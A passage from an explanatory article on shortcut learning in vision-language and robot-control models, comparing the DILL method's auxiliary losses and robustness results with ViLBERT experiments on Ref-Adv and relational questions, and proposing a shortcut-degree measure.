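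DILL succeeded even though the robot's final training data had no minority examples, without which the shortcut in the toy example survives. Its encoders had already learned from pairs that show the same action from different angles, which teach a model to ignore the angle. DILL also makes the shortcut harder to use, rather than only making the intended rule easier. Kim and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the angle, lighting or image noise from the action head's input. The classifiers were right 64.4 per cent of the time for the plain model and 25.4 per cent for DILL, compared with 21.7 per cent by chance.

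The protection covers only the kinds of change that the encoders learned to ignore. On a wider set of simulated tests, DILL averaged 69.1 per cent under visual changes, compared with 57.7 for the best other model and 38.2 for a plain model with the same extra recordings. But when the wording of the instructions changed, DILL's success rate fell from 81.6 to 2.9 per cent, while the best other model scored 70.5. Kim and colleagues describe this as a failure of language grounding. DILL may have learned to recognise each task by its exact wording, which would be another shortcut.

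### What the experiments control for

Neither the 2026 Ref-Adv nor SpuriVerse compares models that differ only in the number of training tasks. That comparison would require training the same architecture on the same images and the same number of examples, once with many kinds of task and once with few. In the 12-in-1 experiments of 2019, Lu and colleagues came closer by training separate models on the same datasets, but they tested those models only on ordinary data.

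DILL's comparisons are stricter than those in the ViLBERT experiment with relational questions. Kim and colleagues gave the same extra recordings to a model without the auxiliary losses, whereas Akula and colleagues controlled for extra data with a different dataset, VQA. Kim and colleagues also kept the auxiliary task and changed only its target. The closest equivalents in the earlier studies are the experiment that used programs from other questions and the VisFIS experiment that used random regions.

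DILL's result is also hard to apply to ViLBERT because the designs differ. Kim and colleagues knew which shortcut they wanted to remove and built their auxiliary target to exclude it. Training on relational questions doesn't explicitly teach ViLBERT to ignore the noun shortcut. DILL's predictions feed directly into the choice of movements, while ViLBERT's auxiliary head has no direct effect on which box the model picks. These differences may explain why DILL almost eliminated its shortcut, while joint training with GQA-Rel only slightly narrowed ViLBERT's gap between Ref-Easy and the 2020 Ref-Adv.

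The robot experiment's measure of shortcut degree would be easy to apply to ViLBERT. Accuracy on the 2020 Ref-Adv counts all wrong boxes the same, whether a noun misled the model or the model failed to recognise an object. But each rewritten phrase reuses words from an original phrase about another object in the same image. The shortcut degree would be how often ViLBERT still picks that original object, measured with and without training on the relational questions.
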